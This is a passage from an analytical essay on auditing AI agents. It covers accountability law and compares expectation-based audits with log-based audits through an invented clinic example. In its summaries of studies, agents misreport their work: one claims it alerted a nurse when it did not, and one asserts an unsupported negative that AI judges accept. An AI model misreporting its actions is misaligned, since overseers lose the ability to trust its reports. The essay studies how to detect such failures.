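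The Act expressly bars people harmed by a model from suing under it, but leaves their rights under other laws intact. According to Wilson Sonsini, New York's law on frontier AI also expressly bars such suits. Under California's law, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, but certain employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

### Auditing the auditors, and the White House accord

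California has begun by regulating auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a state agency must open a registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit". Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. AB 1405 itself doesn't require any company to have one. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, SB 813, provides for independent organisations to verify whether AI systems comply with state law.

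A registered auditor must tell the company what the audit found, on what evidence, and whether the company followed its own safety standards within the scope of the audit. The report must also disclose material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. This disclosure is valuable because it lets a reader tell whether the auditor found no violation or had no way of checking. For example, an auditor who received a log without appointment times would have to say so. The auditor must give the report to the company, but AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it.

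The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. It must not audit its own work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for what the audit covers. Anyone can help hold an auditor accountable by reporting its misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general. However, the public gains no new way to complain about the company.

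On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary, one-page commitment to four layers of controls and audits. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, engage an external auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports.

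Under the accord, the external auditor is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This would cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective, a question that METR's agreed investigation left out. But the company decides what its controls are intended to do. If it designed its monitoring to review one run in a thousand, an auditor could confirm that the monitoring worked as intended even though nearly every run went unreviewed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves.

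These American rules may soon change. A bipartisan bill has been before Congress since July 2026, and the White House has asked a new interagency group to report on AI's risks and opportunities by around the start of February 2027. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

### More duties to keep records than rights to an account

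| Instrument | Who owes what | Record | Who may demand it | What an affected person can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principle | Those who develop, deploy or operate AI should answer for its proper functioning | Traceable datasets, processes and decisions | Not specified | Not specified |
| GDPR | The controller must show that it handles personal data lawfully | Records of processing | The authority, and each person for their own data | Complain, sue and claim compensation |
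| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers must enable and keep logs | Event logs, for at least six months | The authorities | Complain to the authority |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer must explain certain decisions | None specified | The affected person may demand the explanation | Complain to the authority |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers must follow their published framework and have a yearly audit | Audit report, for the model's deployment plus five years | State authorities, with redactions | Report a critical incident, but not sue under the Act |
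| California AB 1405 | Auditors must be independent and justify their findings | Audit report and evidence, for at least ten years | The audited company receives the report, and the state may investigate the auditor | Report the auditor's misconduct |
| White House accord | Six companies promise controls and outside audits | Reports to a board committee | The board committee | Not specified |

Six of the seven entries in the table call for some record or report, but only the GDPR and Article 86 let an affected person demand an account of what happened to her. This count is crude because it treats a one-page promise the same as a regulation with large fines. But the AI Act contains the same difference, since its uniform fines cover missing logs but not refused explanations.

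These laws combine the definitions of accountability in different ways. The AI Act requires logging for traceability and relies on fines to deter violations. Under Illinois law, a company must answer to the state for whether it did what it said it would do. The GDPR gives individuals something like standing, but only over their own data.

Giving authorities the leading role makes sense because a regulator can investigate harms that the people affected never notice, and can read confidential records that a company could not safely show to every complainant. But the affected person then depends on the regulator's interest in her case. If the clinic's agent counts as a triage system, the patient will eventually be able to obtain her data under one law and an explanation under another, but neither law obliges the clinic to see urgent patients within 24 hours. She would have to hold the clinic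 to its promise to do so through contract law, health-care law or a complaint to the health regulator.

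## Auditing an AI agent against expectations and from its logs

Somebody will have to establish whether the clinic kept its promise to the patient, whichever law or institution she turns to. An audit can also establish how often the clinic keeps that promise. The failures an auditor finds depend partly on whether they start from the promise and gather evidence about each patient it covers, or start from the agent's log and look for signs of trouble.

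### What an expectation gives the auditor

An expectation tells the auditor what would count as a failure. Suppose the clinic's log shows 5,000 calendar searches in a month. That number doesn't measure how well the clinic served anyone. If the auditor knows that the clinic owes urgent patients an appointment within 24 hours, the auditor can check whether it met that duty for each urgent report. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write in *ContractEval* that "activity is not a denominator", because a long record of an agent's steps does not show which duties applied to a particular request. (The lead author, Praphul Singh, is not the Singh who co-authored with Chopra.) In one of their examples, a customer-service assistant gives a sensible answer about a refund without checking whether the customer is eligible.

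An expectation can also identify who was let down. Albiston and colleagues say one must always ask to whom a system is accountable and for what. Without an answer, an auditor may give trivial and serious breaches the same weight. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that checks an agent's record against the rules in its instructions. Among 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score for the outcome, AgentPex found at least one broken rule in 48 (83 per cent). One common violation, which few customers would care about, was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. It happened 449 times across 128 of 140 runs. AgentPex also flags cases where the agent skipped a required tool and risked getting a calculation wrong, which could cost a customer money.

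Chopra and Singh name the parties, the condition and the outcome in each accountability requirement, so their requirements look well suited as audit criteria. This use is an inference from their work, since they were writing about how to design organisations and their software and propose no method for auditing AI agents. The main support for the inference is their rule that both parties should be able to observe everything in a requirement, because an auditor can usually obtain evidence that two parties can see.

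Chopra and Singh also criticise methods that "compile out" accountability requirements by turning them into fixed procedures. The clinic might translate its promise into three steps: read the message, search the calendar and send an offer. An auditor could confirm that the agent had completed all three steps even though it offered the patient an appointment on Thursday, three days too late.

This approach is weak where expectations are vague, contested or missing. Participants at a workshop described by Albiston and colleagues warned that people disagree deeply about concepts such as harm and fairness, and that choosing a measure often settles a policy question without anyone noticing. At the clinic, for example, counting patients who were *offered* an appointment within 24 hours would give a better result than counting patients who had one. The participants added that no "code court" exists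 to rule on whether software implements a requirement correctly.

Some AI developers have published expectations that an auditor can use. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 100 statements about how models should behave from six developers' guidelines, then generated prompts to test 16 models against them. They found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent. The test is modest because each developer wrote its own guidelines and one of its own models judged the answers, so a company could do well by promising little or by having a lenient judge. Ahmed and colleagues present passing it as the least one should expect.

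### What a log gives the auditor

Two auditors who disagree about what urgent care requires can still agree that the agent searched the calendar at 09:03. Software can easily check a month of such entries for gaps and alterations. It can also check them while the agent is working, early enough to help the patient. A program monitoring the log could alert a receptionist if the patient still has no appointment after 20 hours, whereas she can complain about a missed 24-hour deadline only once it has passed.

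How well such warnings work depends on the setting. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for predicting from a partial record whether an agent's run would fail. Each method's score was how often it ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one, so guessing would score about 0.5. Scores averaged over four points in the run ranged from 0.534 to 0.818 on 376 software-repair runs, but only from 0.541 to 0.645 on 660 customer-service runs, which are closer to the clinic's work. Even with the complete record, the best score on customer service was 0.665.

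Zhao and colleagues also point out that one cannot tell from a weak score whether the record was too thin or the method too poor. Similarly, when an audit finds nothing wrong, the agent may have performed well, the log may have omitted what mattered, or the auditor may have run the wrong check.

The more basic limitation is that a log shows activity and not whether anyone was wronged. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, observe that ordinary logs record which tools an agent called and with what parameters, but not whether what it told people was true. They propose a fuller record that also preserves the policies the agent was given, the information it retrieved and the messages it sent. An auditor can then make four comparisons:

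| Comparison | A failure at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Information retrieved and what the agent said about it | The calendar shows 14:00 free, but the agent says nothing is free |
| Policy and what the agent said about it | The agent tells the patient that the clinic promises 72 hours |
| Policy and what the agent did | The agent offers Thursday to a patient owed an appointment today |
| What the agent said it did and what it did | The agent says it has alerted a nurse, but sent no alert |

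Cao and colleagues applied this scheme to GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on simulated airline and retail tasks. Depending on the model and task, between 27 and 78 per cent of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation of procedure or poor treatment of the user. These figures call for some caution because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. The researchers read 131 cases themselves and confirmed that the models failed in different ways. They also found faults in the benchmark, including tasks that did not allow for legitimate solutions. An auditor who relies on written expectations therefore also has to check the expectations for errors.

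### A month at the clinic

The figures in this example are invented. The clinic now lets its agent answer the telephone as well as email. The log contains the agent's one-line summary of each call, and the phone system stores the recordings separately. In one month, 200 patients report a symptom on the clinic's urgent list. The agent flags 188 of them as urgent. Of these, 170 get an appointment within 24 hours and 18 do not. The agent misses the other 12, and none of them gets an appointment in time. Nobody turns down a suitable slot, so the clinic owes all 200 an appointment.

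The auditor first checks the log's integrity. The fingerprints match the copies that the regulator holds, so nobody has rewritten the appointment times since the clinic sent those copies. The auditor cannot tell from this check whether the clinic kept its promise to any patient.

The auditor then uses the log to check the promise. For each patient flagged as urgent, the auditor compares the time of her report with the start of her appointment. The auditor finds 18 failures in 188 cases, or 9.6 per cent.

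Finally, the auditor checks the call recordings and patients' complaints. In the recordings, nine callers describe an urgent symptom that the agent left out of its summary. One of them said her chest felt tight, but the log entry was "cough". The auditor finds three more patients through the complaints, whose emails a spam filter had blocked before they reached the agent. The total is now 30 failures in 200 cases, or 15 per cent.

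| Check | Result | What it could not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of the log | Pass | Any standard for judging the entries |
| Promise, using the log alone | 18 failures in 188 (9.6%) | Urgent patients the agent had not flagged |
| Promise, using the log, recordings and complaints | 30 failures in 200 (15%) | Whether the clinic had a good excuse |

The log-only check missed 12 of the 30 failures because it counted only the patients the agent had flagged. If the agent had also failed to flag the 18 patients it could not fit in, the log would have shown 170 promises kept out of 170, although there would still have been 30 failures in 200. A provider that tuned its agent to improve the log-only result might therefore make the agent worse at recognising urgent patients.

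If 8 of the 30 patients had complained, an auditor with only the promise and a complaints file would have known about those 8 failures, but could not have calculated a rate and would have had little idea of the causes. The log supplied the times for the 188 flagged patients and much of the explanation for the 18 failures among them. In 11 of those cases, the calendar was full. In the other 7, the agent found a free slot but held it back because its instructions were to keep afternoons for regular patients.

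These details affect who should fix what. The clinic may need another doctor to prevent failures like the 11, but it can prevent ones like the seven by changing an instruction. The provider has to improve the call summaries, and whoever manages the clinic's email has to fix the spam filter. If the auditor had reported only that 15 per cent of urgent patients waited too long, the clinic might have hired a doctor and solved about a third of the problem.

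Finding the nine misheard callers takes the most work. Suppose the log lists 900 calls as routine and each lasts four minutes. Listening to them all would take 60 hours. A random sample of 100 would take less than seven hours, but it would include one of the nine callers on average and would have about a 34 per cent chance of including none. The auditor would probably do better to start with people who rang back the same day. Software could transcribe the calls and search for the listed symptoms, but it might mistranscribe the same callers the agent misheard.

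The blocked emails are easier to find because the auditor can compare two counts: if the mail system received 640 messages and the agent's log contains 637, three are missing. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of how much of a run a log covers cannot by itself distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that agents may have to mark when each phase of their work begins and ends. The auditor would still have needed a count from another system here, because the agent never began work on the three emails and so would not have marked them.

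The clinic may have good explanations for some of the 30 failures. If its doctors spent those full days on patients in greater danger, the auditor should report that alongside the count.

### The nearest thing to a comparison

No published study appears to compare what auditors find in the same working AI agents when they start from expectations and when they start from logs. *ContractEval* comes closest, but it tests AI judges on constructed cases.

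Singh and colleagues wrote ten procedures, such as a customer-service process, as lists of duties and when each applied. They prepared 200 correct examples of an assistant following the procedures, then made six faulty versions of each example. These omitted a required step, took the wrong branch, changed the order, added an unsupported action, broke a general rule or produced the wrong form of output. Many still ended with a plausible answer.

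Four language models then tried to find the faults. Judges that saw the instructions and the final response missed 58 per cent of the faulty cases on average. Judges that also saw the record of the assistant's actions did only somewhat better, missing 49 per cent. The best of these, GPT-5.4, missed 29 per cent.

Giving GPT-5.4 a full statement of the duties that applied to each request did not improve its detection rate. It still accepted 157 of the 200 examples with a missing step and 185 of the 200 with steps in the wrong order, and these made up nearly all its misses. Singh and colleagues got much better results when a program matched each duty to evidence that the assistant had performed it. When people had prepared the duties and evidence in a structured form, the program found every fault. When a language model had to extract the evidence from the text, the program correctly classified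 98 to 100 per cent of cases as faulty or sound, and named the right kind of fault in 90 to 92 per cent.

The perfect score shows only that the method works when its inputs are right, because the researchers planted faults of the kinds the program checks for. They also wrote and checked the lists of duties themselves, and a second check covered only two of the ten procedures. Real failures may combine several faults or happen when the log is incomplete. But the results suggest that an auditor should go through the duties one at a time, because reading the log with the clinic's promise in mind may not be enough to notice that something is missing.

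### Evidence of what did not happen

It is hard to show from any log that something did not happen. Albiston and colleagues distinguish positive requirements, which say what a system must do, from negative ones, which say what it must not do. They consider evidence about prohibited behaviour much more complicated and, in some applications, impossible to automate fully. Designers may still be able to choose a few actions whose tamper-evident record would support the claim that the system obeyed the prohibition. They must choose those actions, and work out the argument connecting them to the claim, when they design the system.

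Suppose the clinic promises that its agent will not discard urgent messages unread. No log entry can directly show that the agent kept this promise. The clinic could have the mail system number each incoming message and require the agent to log that number when it opens the message. The auditor could then check the messages whose numbers are missing from the agent's log. If the clinic did not set this up before the agent went into service, the auditor would have to reconstruct the list of incoming messages from whatever records the mail system kept.

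An auditor should also be careful when an agent reports that something did not happen. In one *GroundEval* (2026) test, an agent had to determine whether anyone had created a particular page in a company's document system and, if not, which step had been missed. The agent replied that nobody had created the page. Two AI judges scored its answer 0.90 and 0.85 because it read plausibly. A score calculated from the agent's recorded searches was 0.273, because the agent had looked in few of the places where the page might have been.

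This is a single example, and the answer could have been right by luck. But the same lesson applies to human auditors. If an auditor writes that no other urgent patients went unnoticed, the regulator should ask which recordings, mailboxes and complaints the auditor searched.

### How record-keeping changes the work

So far, the clinic example has assumed that keeping records doesn't change how staff work. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when people know that records may be used to judge them. It builds on Philip Agre's 1993 use of "capture" to describe how organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. An organisation divides an activity into units, defines how the units fit together and gets people to work accordingly. It then collects and analyses data on them. The paper calls this kind of rearrangement, and its wider effects,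 "accountability capture" when organisations keep records to make algorithmic systems accountable.

One example of this process is software that monitors office attendance by counting employees' badge scans. Some employees responded by scanning in and going home, a practice known as coffee badging. Amazon then began to count only visits of at least two hours. Each change made the record more detailed but also gave employees a new definition of attendance to work around.

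To see whether such things happen in practice, Chappidi and colleagues used the recruitment platform Prolific to screen 400 professionals with software development experience. They surveyed 100 who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience. They answered multiple-choice questions and could add comments.

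| What respondents reported | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Their organisation automatically records information about its system | 87 |
| Record-keeping produced changes in the organisation | 58 |
| Employees changed their behaviour after record-keeping began | 22 |
| Employees tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23 |
| The organisation uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47 |
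| The organisation must record information it would prefer not to | 16 |

Of the 58 respondents who reported changes in their organisation, 50 considered them positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful with orders and customer details. Others described staff who felt watched and became less active. One respondent had seen people change large amounts of information to meet their performance targets, then change it back after the audit.

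An auditor who examined the database only on the day of the audit would find it in good order. A tamper-evident log could expose that trick, but only if it recorded every edit and the auditor looked at entries from before and after the audit. At the clinic, a receptionist might remove the urgent flag from a patient nobody could see in time. The log would record this edit, but a program that counted only patients still flagged at the end of the day would miss that patient.

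The survey cannot show how common such behaviour is. The respondents were an online sample reporting on their own workplaces, and the researchers had no comparison group of similar organisations without record-keeping. They also asked about algorithmic systems in general, so the results may not apply to AI agents. But the survey gives the auditor good reason to seek some evidence from people whose performance is not being measured. Patients know when they asked for help and when they saw a doctor, and they have no performance target to meet.

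Whole industries can adapt to records too. Albiston and colleagues describe how some organisations adopt visible signs of compliance, others copy them to gain legitimacy, and people eventually treat the signs as compliance itself, so that the regulated firms in effect decide what the rule means. The same could happen with tamper-evident logging. If every clinic advertised a secure log and regulators accepted it as proof of accountability, the clinic in the example would pass even though it left 30 patients waiting.

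### Cheap actions and expensive reviews

Cost will push many organisations towards checking only logs. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that AI makes each additional action very cheap, but anyone who disputes an action still needs a person to examine their case. The accountability lag is the growing gap between how fast AI expands an organisation's activities and how fast the organisation's ability to govern them grows.

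In the invented month, software could check all 188 flagged cases in seconds. Carefully reviewing the 30 failures would take 22.5 hours at 45 minutes each, plus the time needed to find the 12 that the agent missed. A manager with a limited budget might well settle for the 9.6 per cent figure.

Organisations often respond to this pressure by keeping a person formally in charge who no longer has time to examine the work. The essay cites reports that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A log of such a system could contain a doctor's approval for every denial, so an auditor who checked only for approvals would find nothing wrong. But an auditor who expected a doctor to have examined each claim could use the times in the same log to show that this was hardly possible.

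The essay uses the economic term "elasticity" for how much an organisation's capacity to explain, intervene and correct grows as its operations grow. It gives no formula and says none is necessary, but an economist would divide the percentage increase in capacity by the percentage increase in operations. Suppose the clinic's agent handles ten times as many requests, an increase of 900 per cent, and the clinic raises the time for reviewing complaints from 10 to 15 hours a week, an increase of 50 per cent. The elasticity is 50/900, or about 0.06.

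A low elasticity is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that oversight has become inadequate. If the number of urgent patients rose from 200 to 2,000 while the failure rate fell from 15 to 3 per cent, the number of failures would rise from 30 to 60. The clinic would then need only twice as much time for individual reviews, even with ten times as many urgent patients. But the clinic could claim this only if it knew the true failure rate, which the log alone did not show.

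Stanford Law School's essay contains no data beyond the reported examples. Its most useful suggestion is to measure accountability by whether an affected person can contest a decision, obtain an explanation and compel a correction. This is close to Chopra and Singh's idea of standing, but the essay covers more fully whether anyone has time to respond. For example, a patient may be entitled to complain but get no response if one receptionist has 400 complaints to read.

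The clinic could free up some of that time by having software settle the 170 cases in which the log shows a timely appointment, and occasionally checking the results with patients. Staff could then spend their hours on the known failures, the complaints and a search for patients whom the agent missed. The clinic would lose this benefit if it used the software's figure as a reason to cut the staff.

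### An order of work

No trial has tested a complete procedure for auditing AI agents in this way, but the evidence favours starting with expectations and then choosing records to suit them. An auditor who starts with the log is likely to miss what it omits, as the clinic's auditor did by counting only flagged patients.

The auditor should first identify who owes each duty and to whom, including the provider's separate duty to the clinic. Otherwise, the clinic and the provider can each blame the other when the agent mishears a caller.

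Next, the parties should write down each expectation with its condition in terms that both can observe. People affected by the agent should have a say at this stage. If the parties cannot agree, the auditor can report results under both versions, such as 24 and 36 hours.

Only then, as Kroll advises, should the clinic and provider decide what to record. Each part of the promise calls for particular evidence, preferably with a source outside the agent's log to check it against:

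| Part of the promise | Record needed | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| The patient reports a listed symptom | The original message or recording and its time of arrival | Counts from the mail and phone systems |
| She has an appointment within 24 hours | The start time and whether she was seen | The doctor's notes or the patient |
| She releases the clinic by declining a slot | The offer and her reply | Her copy of the messages |
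| The clinic explains a failure | The calendar, the agent's instructions and who approved them | Interviews with staff |

Auditing against a promise also limits what the clinic has to collect. The auditor has reason to hear what a caller said about her symptoms, but no reason to keep a record of how quickly each receptionist types. The clinic should also decide in advance whether anyone may use the records to monitor staff.

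Once the records are in place, software can check the log's integrity and compare each recorded case with the promise. The auditor should then look outside the log for omissions, because the log won't show an error for a patient who is missing from it. Comparing message counts takes little enough effort to do every day. Listening to calls takes much more, so the auditor might combine a small random sample with calls after which the patient rang again or went to an emergency department. The auditor should report how much they searched as well as how many failures they found.

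The clinic also needs a way to receive complaints before, during and after the audit. Whoever receives a patient's complaint must have the authority to find her a doctor that day, and an outside body should hear it if the clinic does not answer. The auditor should receive the complaints too, since they may be the only evidence of failures like the three blocked emails.

Some complaints will concern harms that no written expectation covers. Albiston and colleagues say that when a system causes such a harm, the people who maintain it must change the system to stop the harm and enable it to produce evidence that the harm has stopped. If a patient who lost her sight persuades the clinic to add loss of vision to its urgent list, the clinic has to change the agent's instructions and start recording how soon such patients see a doctor. Without those records, the next auditor could confirm that the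 list is longer, but not that patients with failing sight get help sooner.
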